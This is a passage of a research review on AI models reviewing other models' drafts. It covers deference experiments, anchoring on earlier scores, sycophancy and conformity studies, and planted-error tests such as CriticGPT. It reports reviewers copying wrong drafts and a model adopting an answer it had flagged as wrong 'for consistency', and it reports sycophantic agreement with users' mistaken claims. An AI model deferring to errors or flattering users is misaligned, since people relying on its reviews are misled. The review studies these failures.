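With the roles swapped, the stronger model wrote and the weaker one reviewed.

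| Task | Pair, swapped | Writer alone | Real draft | Draft hidden | Null draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | −14.6 | −5.1 | +14.6 |
| GPQA | 2 | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 | −55.6 | −3.5 | +26.8 |
| HLE | 1 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.5 | −3.8 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| HLE | 2 | 41.7 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 10.0 | −30.6 | −1.1 | +12.0 |
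| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 59.5 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 61.4 | −7.3 | +9.2 | +3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 26.5 | −15.6 | −1.7 | +25.1 |

The content effect is now positive in all six rows and significant in all except HLE for pair 1. Good drafts helped weak reviewers, but on multiple choice the reviewers' final answers were still less accurate than the drafts. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone and 57.6% with Gemini 3 Flash's drafts, which were 89.9% correct. It would have scored 32 points higher if it had deferred every time.

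*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) offers some evidence that help from strong models is beneficial. It had strong models write editorials, prose explanations of how to solve a programming problem, for other models to turn into code. Each coding model did at least as well with these editorials as with its own, and often much better.

### How far to trust the null draft

The multiple-choice placeholder contains an answer letter, which may itself act as an anchor. An experiment on competition mathematics makes this plausible. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, solutions to unrelated problems in place of attempts at the problem it was asked to solve. Its accuracy was 16.4 points lower than on a fresh attempt, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched one of the irrelevant answers it was shown.

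If the arbitrary letter lowers the null-draft score, it makes real drafts look better than they are. In Ning and colleagues' main experiment, the null draft changed strong reviewers' multiple-choice scores by less than two points. It lowered weak reviewers' scores in all four cases, but never significantly. Strong drafts still help on GPQA when measured against the draft-hidden score instead, though the benefit falls from 14.6 to 9.6 points for pair 1 and from 26.8 to 23.3 for pair 2.

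A null draft is also easy to recognise. The multiple-choice version contains a statement that it does not address the question, and the stub contains a comment that it is unrelated to the task. A reviewer that sees this may start afresh, which would make the null-draft run a draft-hidden run with different wording.

That possibility matters for the large effect of the scaffold on code, where the stub raised GPT-5-mini from 61.1% to 87.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 43.1% to 86.0%. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stub gives the reviewer a submission to complete instead of an open-ended writing task, so the reviewer produces a whole program with proper input and output. They also tested whether the stub's function name gave something away, and ruled this out because a generic stub scored 86.4% and 85.1%.

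Independent test results suggest instead that the direct prompt pushed GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash far below their usual scores, and the stub returned them to their usual level. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard, GPT-5-mini scored 86.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 85.6% without any draft or stub. Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Flash 90.8% with reasoning switched on. Flash Lite also scored far below its usual level as a writer, at 50.6% against 80.1% on the Vals AI leaderboard. Only GPT-4o-mini scored about the same in the experiment and in independent testing. These comparisons are loose because the test operators use their own prompts and grading, but differences of 25 to 40 points still need an explanation.

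Output format is one possible explanation, because a grader that can't run a program marks it wrong even if its algorithm is right. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text sometimes interfered with the extraction of its code and lowered its first-attempt score. Ning and colleagues' counts are consistent with a formatting problem. Of the 306 problems that GPT-5-mini solved with the stub but not directly, the weaker Flash Lite had solved 202 directly, so most were probably not too hard for GPT-5-mini.

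If the reviewers' real ability on these problems is close to 86%, the code results look much more like the multiple-choice results. Nearly all of pair 2's gain, from 28.5% to 78.1%, would come from re-solving the problems, and the scaffold effect would almost vanish. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o-mini's review raised Gemini 3 Flash's programs from 43.7% to 51.6%, although GPT-4o-mini solved only 28.2% alone. A format fault could also explain this result, because a weak model can fix the form of a program without being able to devise the algorithm.

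The evidence for the negative content effect is stronger, because the real-draft and null-draft runs share the same instruction. Whether weak code drafts appear to help or hurt still depends on the choice of control. When GPT-5-mini saw Flash Lite's program, it scored 22.8 points higher than in its draft-hidden run and 3.1 points lower than in its null-draft run. The null-draft run is probably the better baseline here, since it matches the model's normal performance.

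All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard had Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5% in November 2026, or about seven wrong answers in 198. A writer that accurate leaves a reviewer too few errors for this experiment to measure anything. Vals AI has also stopped running LiveCodeBench on new models because scores are saturated. It is unknown whether harder tasks would produce the same effects in current models.

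### Other experiments with a hidden draft

In Farmanfarmaian's main experiment, too, the value of a draft depended on whether it was right. Qwen3-4B received four candidate solutions to a competition problem and had to produce an answer. When all four were wrong, it scored 15.5%, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem from scratch. When at least two were right, it scored 88.7%, compared with 59.7% from scratch. Without the 27.7% for comparison, the 15.5% could be mistaken for a gain from combining useful pieces of wrong solutions.

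The candidates also seem to have cut the model's work short. On problems where every candidate was wrong, the model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens (pieces of words) with the candidates and 8,310 without them. The loss in accuracy is less certain than its size suggests, because it depends on about 20 problems where the results differed with and without the candidates. Wrong solutions to the right problem were not measurably more harmful than irrelevant solutions, so the specific errors in them may not have caused the loss.

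*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) measured anchoring directly in code generation. Small coding models attempted 378 Python tasks and had up to eight further tries at any program that failed its tests. In one condition the model saw only the original task, and in another it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks without seeing its failures and 68.8% when it saw them. Models produced a near-copy of their previous program in 33–68% of retries when they saw it and in 2–14% when they did not.

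The penalty shrank as first attempts improved. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% without its failed programs and 80.2% with them, a difference that was not significant. A second model family showed the same trend. This agrees with Ning and colleagues' finding that weak drafts harm and strong ones help. Unlike Farmanfarmaian, Verma found no measurable harm from irrelevant solutions, perhaps because Verma presented them as solved examples from other tasks, while Farmanfarmaian put them where candidate answers belonged.

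Self-review produced similar results on multiple-choice questions. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers to 709 mathematics questions. For four of the models, revision was statistically indistinguishable from a second independent attempt, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was slightly worse. When models revised one another's answers, the results were consistent with solving the questions again: only the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, improved most of the others' work, and it helped most when it outperformed the original model by the widest margin.

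*Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports a result more favourable to drafts. When the answer options stayed the same, a draft raised the number of correct answers from 92 to 118 out of 198, with 39 wrong answers becoming right and 13 right answers becoming wrong. The study was unusual because it examined whether a model submits a final answer at all, and in pilot runs with a limit of 32 tokens, none of 390 calls did. A draft probably helps a model more when it has few tokens to work out the answer itself.

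Evidence about the error can help too. Arimbur gave models the error messages from their failed programs and found that repair compared better with fresh attempts as models became more capable. Very small models may be unable to use such information. In İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026), models of up to 1.5 billion parameters produced passing programs for 10 of 40 hard tasks when given information about previous errors, and for 12 when given a placebo of the same form with no useful content. The sample is too small to show that the information and the placebo worked equally well.

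### Noticing an error and fixing it

These experiments can show where a gain comes from, but they can't show whether the reviewer noticed a particular error. The re-solving effect is calculated from two runs in which the reviewer never sees a draft. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 105 drafts for problems it could have solved itself, and it may have found the mistake in all of them or in none.

Tao and colleagues tried to measure detection separately by comparing how often models revised wrong answers and right ones. Wrong answers were 3 to 21 times as likely to change, which the researchers interpret as a sign of detection. But a model that simply answered the question again would show some of the same pattern, because the answers it is least sure of are more often wrong and more likely to change.

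In their other test, they told each model whether its answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. Llama 3.1 405B then corrected only 16.8% of its wrong answers and GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, while a random choice among the three remaining options would have corrected 33.3%. Even a reviewer that has been told an answer is wrong may fail to fix it, so an uncorrected error doesn't prove that the reviewer missed it.

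A reviewer's warning can also fail to change the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared two systems on mathematics problems, one with a dedicated reviewer and one that used discussion among peers. The dedicated reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors 86.1% of the time, more often than those in the discussion, but this precision did not account for the difference in accuracy between the systems. The model that solved the problems could acknowledge a warning and still keep its answer. If only the final answer were scored, the error would count as missed even though the reviewer had caught it.

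## Experiments that change the answer the reviewer is shown

Hiding a draft removes its conclusion, its reasoning and the presence of an answer all at once. Researchers can find out which of these a reviewer follows by keeping the draft and changing either its conclusion or what the prompt says about its source, and Gong and colleagues did both.

### Giving the reviewer its own evidence

The 750 tasks came from five benchmarks. BIRD tasks (150) require writing database queries. HotpotQA (200), MuSiQue (160) and 2WikiMultihopQA (120) contain questions that need facts from several passages, and DROP (120) tests reading comprehension. GPT-4o-mini wrote the main drafts. Five models reviewed them: GPT-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each reviewer worked with and without its own evidence (the passages, or a description of the database), and with and without the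 draft. In runs without the draft, a short placeholder replaced it in the prompt.

GPT-4o-mini scored as follows as a reviewer, in percent:

| Task | Neither | Evidence only | Draft only | Evidence and draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 4.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 40.0 |
| MuSiQue | 14.6 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 86.8 |

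On HotpotQA, the passages more than doubled the reviewer's score when there was no draft, and added nothing when there was one. Except on BIRD, evidence never added more than two points when the reviewer could see the draft. Half of the HotpotQA drafts were wrong, and on those questions GPT-4o-mini scored 57.4% with the passages alone and 37.0% with both the passages and the draft, so the passages contained useful information that the drafts lacked.

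### Right answers lost and wrong answers recovered

Gong and colleagues counted an item as solvable if the reviewer got it right from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs. Across the 25 combinations of reviewer and benchmark, the reviewers got 297 of 2,667 solvable items (11.1%) wrong after seeing the draft. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% (24 of 75) for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

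In most of these losses, the reviewer copied the writer's mistake. In an audit of 82 of them from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the reviewer gave the same wrong answer as the draft in 77 (94%). If each question had five plausible wrong answers, the two would match by chance about 20% of the time.

Drafts also rescued items that the reviewer would have missed. Adding up the published counts for every benchmark except DROP gives the following totals, out of 630 items per reviewer:

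| Reviewer | Right alone | Lost with draft | Wrong alone | Recovered with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 361 | 43 (12%) | 269 | 74 (28%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 388 | 50 (13%) | 242 | 72 (30%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 (17%) | 175 | 27 (15%) |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 (11%) | 147 | 12 (8%) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 497 | 51 (10%) | 133 | 17 (13%) |

The two weakest reviewers had net gains of 31 and 22 items, while the three strongest lost between 34 and 49 items each. With DROP included, showing the draft changed scores by an average of −0.6 points (confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3). We can infer little about any one pair of models from that average, because the effect depends on which model is stronger, as it did when Ning and colleagues swapped the models' roles.

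The effect of showing the draft depended on its quality. With better drafts from GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen-Plus, the score rose in all six combinations tested, though two of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.4's drafts added 29.3 points on MuSiQue.

Even a wrong draft can help. Kimi K2.6 wrote 87 wrong drafts on MuSiQue. Seeing them lowered the reviewer's score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions it could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the reviewer picked it out even though Kimi's final answer was different. This is closer to detecting an error than to re-solving the question, since the reviewer needed the draft to correct it.

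GPT-4o-mini accepted 61 of 100 wrong HotpotQA drafts, though it could have correctly answered 23 of those 61 questions without the draft. Deference therefore accounts for a larger share of the missed errors here than on BIRD, the database task described earlier, where it accounted for about one in eight.

### Reversing the conclusion

If a reviewer's answer follows the draft's conclusion, changing the conclusion should change the answer. Gong and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.7 Max, rewrite each draft to reach the opposite verdict in the same step-by-step format. Wrong drafts became right and right drafts became wrong, while the reviewer's evidence stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini's scores moved as expected:

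| Task | Original draft | No draft | Draft as written | Draft reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA | Right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue | Wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue | Right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

The second row is the most informative because the reviewer could answer most of these questions without a draft. It scored 90.8% from the passages alone, but only 57.0% when shown a corrupted draft. In all 11 combinations of reviewer and benchmark tested, corrupting a right conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it.

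The rewriting also changed much of the reasoning, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the conclusion. In a stricter version, the editing model changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the draft's reasoning supported one answer but its conclusion gave another. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o-mini then lost 12 of 48 right answers and DeepSeek lost 13 of 51. On HotpotQA, they lost 9 of 81 and 10 of 80. Kimi lost only 3 of 49 on MuSiQue and 2 of 83 on HotpotQA, which could be chance.

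With the small edit on BIRD, the three reviewers together lost only one of 113 right answers. Yet the writer's own mistakes did the most damage on BIRD. A query with a mismatched last line may be easy to reject, while the writer's real mistakes come with reasoning that supports them. If so, that reasoning causes much of the harm on this kind of task.

### Four other explanations

A reviewer might follow the draft out of politeness, because the prompt calls it a teammate's work. To test this, Gong and colleagues kept the wrong HotpotQA drafts and changed the label. The table shows how many right answers each reviewer lost.

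| Label on the draft | GPT-4o-mini (of 64) | DeepSeek V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi K2.6 (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft hidden | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, but evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Chance could explain the difference between any two labels. This rules out a large effect of the word "teammate" for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Kimi had too few losses to support much of a conclusion, and the same test on MuSiQue had only 8 to 15 usable questions per reviewer. A plain instruction to trust the evidence over the draft, shown in the last row, also made no clear difference.

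A second possibility is that re-examination by itself makes a model change some right answers. The test used the same two-step review for both groups of runs, giving one group the draft and the other a placeholder. On HotpotQA questions with wrong drafts, GPT-4o-mini got 34 right only with the placeholder and 5 right only with the draft. For DeepSeek, the counts were 9 and 0. Re-examination by itself therefore can't account for the losses. Kimi's counts, 4 and 0, point the same way but are too small to be conclusive.

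When Gong and colleagues had the reviewer answer from the evidence before it saw the draft, it still gave up right answers for wrong ones. So the harm occurs even when the reviewer has already formed its own answer. This is a problem for a popular design, in which the reviewer solves the task and then compares its answer with the draft.

The last possible explanation is the scoring, because a reviewer can lose marks for adding words to a right answer. More lenient scoring of yes-or-no answers reduced the losses on some benchmarks but didn't remove them. In the labelling experiment, the reviewers' answers matched the draft's wrong answer in 49 of 51 losses under the "teammate" label, 45 of them word for word. None of the 51 losses was on a yes-or-no question.

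### What reviewers write when they follow a wrong draft

Gong and colleagues also asked four models to reason step by step. They then read the reasoning in 112 cases where a reviewer went from a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 mostly gave an answer with no real reasoning. DeepSeek and Kimi nearly always cited the relevant evidence but still gave the draft's answer.

One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and DeepSeek answered "Richter" when it worked alone. When it reviewed a draft that answered Wang, it wrote in its reasoning that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", which reasonably counts as detecting the error, but it still adopted that answer "for consistency".

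In other cases, the reviewer seems to read the passages in a way that favors the draft. Asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, DeepSeek had found two wins in the passages and correctly chosen the later one, a cup match in December 2010. When the draft said March 2005, it quoted only the league win from that date and called it the most recent. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer, so we can't tell from these traces why the reviewer switched, only that it hadn't simply overlooked the passages.

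Step-by-step reasoning was a poor defence against the writer's natural mistakes. On HotpotQA it changed the rate of lost answers by no more than two points for three models, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%. It did help Kimi on MuSiQue, but the paired comparison covers only 11 questions. It worked much better against conflicts the researchers had injected, cutting DeepSeek's rate on HotpotQA from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. A safeguard that performs well against injected errors may therefore do little about the errors a writer actually makes.

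### Removing suspect drafts

If wrong drafts do harm, a system could try to withhold them. Withholding only the drafts known to be wrong raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 10.9 points on BIRD, 6.7 on MuSiQue and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Withholding every draft lowered the scores by 1.3, 7.7 and 21.8 points respectively.

A real system has to guess which drafts are wrong. Let g be the gain from removing a wrong draft and l the loss from removing a right one. If a detector has precision P, removing the drafts it flags pays off only when Pg is greater than (1 − P)l, so the break-even precision is

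P = l / (g + l).

On BIRD, removing a right draft lowered the score by 20.7 points and removing a wrong one raised it by 10.9, so a detector choosing which drafts to remove would have to be right about 66% of the time to break even (20.7 / (10.9 + 20.7)). On 2WikiMultihopQA, the loss was 25.4 points and the gain only 1.7, so the detector would have to be right about 94% of the time.

Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. Its precision was 92% on BIRD but 35% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where only 16 of the 120 drafts were wrong and false alarms outnumbered correct flags. Withholding the flagged drafts raised the BIRD score from 40.0% to 46.0% and lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score from 74.2% to 73.0%. Those changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, but both are in the direction expected from the break-even line. The detector found only 61% of the wrong drafts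 on BIRD and 44% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Having a different model re-solve the flagged items without seeing the draft did better still, reaching 49.3% on BIRD. Across eight replacement models, the model's accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in how much it recovered. The replacement could come from the same developer. GPT-4.1-mini, which is about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, recovered 17.4 points on the wrong drafts.

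Reviewers improved most when a note pointed to the actual conflict between the draft and the evidence. They improved less when the note gave only a general warning that the draft might contain errors, and not at all when it pointed to a made-up conflict. Writing the most useful note required knowing where the error was, so the method can't be used in practice, and its gains are an upper limit on what such notes can achieve.

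### How far these results reach

The models are old, as in Ning and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o-mini, the main writer, dates from 2024, and its drafts were wrong on 61% of the BIRD tasks. The experiments with other writers suggest that the harm on single items persists, but those writers are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The tasks all have short, checkable answers, and the reviewer received ideal evidence, such as the exact passages it needed. A reviewer of a long report, however, can accept one part and reject another, and it often has to find its own evidence. The experiments also cover only a single handoff from writer to reviewer. Gong and colleagues ran a three-stage pilot, but 30 questions are too few to show whether errors accumulate or diminish from stage to stage.

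The baseline may also understate how well the reviewer can answer without a draft. GPT-4o-mini answered 87% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly as a writer, but only 52% as a reviewer with the passages and no draft. Some of the gap may be because the writer produced reasoning, while the reviewer mostly went straight to a short answer. A reviewer that reasoned first might gain less from good drafts than this one did. More items might also count as solvable for it, so it would have more right answers to lose.

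### Earlier scores and labels

A reviewer may also see an earlier verdict on the draft, for instance when a system sends a rejected text back for revision and keeps the old score in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score affects the next one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, the researchers added a statement that the text was a revision, an attempt number, and a previous score drawn at random from below the pass mark.

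Across 192,000 attempted gradings, seven of the eight models gave significantly lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Such drops can make a text near the cut-off fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points on the same texts. Code review was the least affected category, with an average drop of 0.05 points compared with about 0.3 in the other three, but it included only five texts.

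It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the strict sense. A pull towards the previous score should be stronger when that score is further away. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, as if it were responding only to the earlier failure. But for one summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score. Every previous score was a failing one, and the prompt also gave an attempt number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of being told that the text had failed.

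Some response to an earlier score is also reasonable, since the models could not know that it was random. But the second score is then not independent of the first, so a system that counts them as separate opinions is partly counting the first one twice.

The same researchers found a similar effect with labels on real data. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 messages from a compliance system into three categories, with human labels as the standard. On messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time by itself and 11.3% of the time when it saw the old label. For messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt, and 17 of GPT-4.1's 167 right answers (10%) changed to match it. A warning to ignore the metadata removed the average loss of accuracy on these messages, but did not help with the numerical scores in the one case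 tested.

### Is deference social?

Research on sycophancy and conformity offers a social explanation for deference. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, and researchers often attribute it to training on human approval. Conformity is agreement with a group. If a reviewer defers for either reason, changing who seems to be speaking or listening should change how often it defers. Those changes should have little effect if the reviewer defers because it gives too much weight to any answer in its input.

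Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them the answers of six invented peers. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when three peers were right and the others split among different wrong answers, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six peers who all gave the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. That comparison is uneven because the questions a model misses at first are harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped.

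Titles had a modest effect in that experiment. When the peers were split, calling one of them a "team leader" or similar raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6%. The effect seemed much larger when more peers had titles, but those peers also formed a larger bloc behind one answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of authority from the effect of numbers. Following the larger group isn't necessarily a response to social influence either, because six independent answers are better evidence than one.

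In the most direct test, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models questions they could answer, but added a sentence backing a wrong option. They attributed the same claim to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed credible outside sources far more often than the user, and the user somewhat more often than an acquaintance. When the prompt said that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer, the models followed the user's mistake about as often as before. A separate check showed that they had understood who would see the answer, so it is hard to explain their behavior as trying to win the user's approval.

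Training for approval may still strengthen the tendency. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3 8B with the version trained to follow instructions, using wrong claims backed by several authorities. The base version agreed with about 61% of the claims, and the instruction-trained version agreed with 91% to 96%, depending on the order of the prompt. The wording of a claim can matter too. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models yielded more to "I believe" than to "They believe", whatever expertise the user claimed.

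Whether a model takes an answer to be its own also matters. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and then asked again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing the first answer made no difference when the prompt credited it to another model. So showing a model an answer doesn't always make it stick to that answer, and self-review has a source of deference that cross-model review may avoid. Disagreement, by contrast, moved the model too far from its first answer. Advice against that answer shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while advice in favour shifted it by roughly the right amount.

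Labels affected the results in Shapira and colleagues' experiment but not in Gong and colleagues', probably because of how much text came with them. Shapira's claims were one sentence long, which left the source as the only basis for judging them. Gong's drafts contained several sentences of reasoning, and a label has less influence when the reasoning is convincing. An experiment that varied the label and the reasoning independently would test this explanation. The best-supported account so far is that models treat a draft as evidence and often give it more weight than it deserves. Social cues change that weight, but models also defer to drafts without them.

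On this account, it will be hard to remove deference without also making a model less willing to accept correct suggestions. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B, out of billions, that supported agreement with users' mistakes, and set them to zero. The model became less sycophantic, but it also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. Differences between finished models follow the same pattern. Given a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A reviewer chosen because it resists wrong drafts may therefore resist correct ones too.

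## Tests on documents with known errors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to infer from the final answer what a reviewer had noticed. They can measure detection more directly by planting errors in a document or having experts mark the existing ones. A model then lists the document's suspected errors, and the researchers compare that list with the known errors. A match is a hit, and a finding that matches no known error usually counts as a false alarm.

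A reviewer that misses an error in such a test may have deferred to the draft or been unable to find the error. To tell which, researchers would have to test the same reviewer on the same error without the draft's framing, and few studies do so.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors tried each bug on an existing critic model, aiming for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them. They agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to check against, which was one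 reason for planting bugs.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. But the models also invented more bugs than the contractors did. Critics that caught more real bugs also made more claims and invented more bugs. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

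### The same model in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better without the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something unsuited to the real environment, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one program wrongly counted Saturdays as business days.

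The first study had four conditions, all with Claude as the reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song reused them and added six with reviewers from other developers. Each of the ten conditions had 90 sessions. The main score, F1, combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the results. All scores are percentages.

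| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session, second review | Conversation and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude, new session | Request and document | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, new session | Document only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and document | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
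| GPT-5.4 | Document only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and document | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Document only | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and document | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Document only | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

Song's correction to *Cross-Context Review* found no significant difference between a fresh session, which averaged 28.6%, and ordinary self-review, which averaged 27.1% (p = 0.26). The paper's first version had reported that the fresh session did better in all three runs. In the corrected results, the fresh session scored higher in the first run (37.2% to 25.7%) but lower in the second (25.0% to 28.6%). Song excluded the third self-review run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so they may not be genuine model output. Including that run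 would have made the difference significant.

After the correction, one difference remained significant. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for the fresh session (p = 0.004). The drafting history may not be the cause, because the prompt for the second review asked Claude to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. Pooling both same-session reviews avoids this problem, but Song gives the pooled figure only for the first run. In that run, the two reviews together matched 53 of the 150 errors, compared with 56 for one fresh-session review in its best run. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that asking again in the same conversation is a poor use of a second call.

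The measurements have other weaknesses. None of the same-model records include the model's raw output, so nobody can verify them. The matching program counts a finding as a hit if it scores two points, and naming the right line earns three, so a reviewer could get credit for flagging the right line for the wrong reason. Nobody checked the program's decisions by hand. It also compares keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the scores of the many fresh-session reviews written in English.

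### What the drafting conversation adds

A study of software designs gives clearer evidence about the effect of the drafting history. In Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, one session, the elephant, develops a design with a person over a long conversation, and new sessions, the goldfish, review it without seeing that conversation. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents and used a model to write a drafting conversation for each document. A Claude Opus model then reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it. The table gives the percentage of defects it detected.

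| Defect | With the conversation | Document only |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing | 94.8 | 62.4 |
| The document conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| The error is visible in the document | 87.5 | 88.4 |

The result in the second row was almost guaranteed, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a reviewer detected from the document alone in trial runs. In one example, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes, and nothing in it suggests that this is wrong. The first row is more informative. A reader can sometimes guess that a decision is missing, but 43 of the 141 missing decisions escaped all three document-only reviews.

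The third row bears on deference because the prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. If models go easy on work they take to be their own, this should have made the reviewer more lenient. But it detected visible errors about as often as before, and the statistical margin rules out a difference of more than about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. However, the reviewer hadn't actually written the design, and the prompt named the kinds of defect to look for. A long working session, with reversed decisions and dead ends, might still make a reviewer worse at finding errors.

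Song's results seem to show the opposite, since withholding the original request tended to raise F1. It rose by 4.8 points for Claude in a new session (p = 0.057), 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer without the requirements judges the document on its merits instead of checking it against a list. The gains are uncertain. Song did not test the cross-model gains for significance, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero.

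Differences in the kind of error probably explain much of the apparent conflict. Most of Song's planted errors seem to be visible in the document alone, so the reviewer gains little from seeing the request. Many of Farrag's can only be found by comparing the document with what people agreed. A team that cares about both kinds could run one review with the requirements and another without them.

### How much two reviewers overlap

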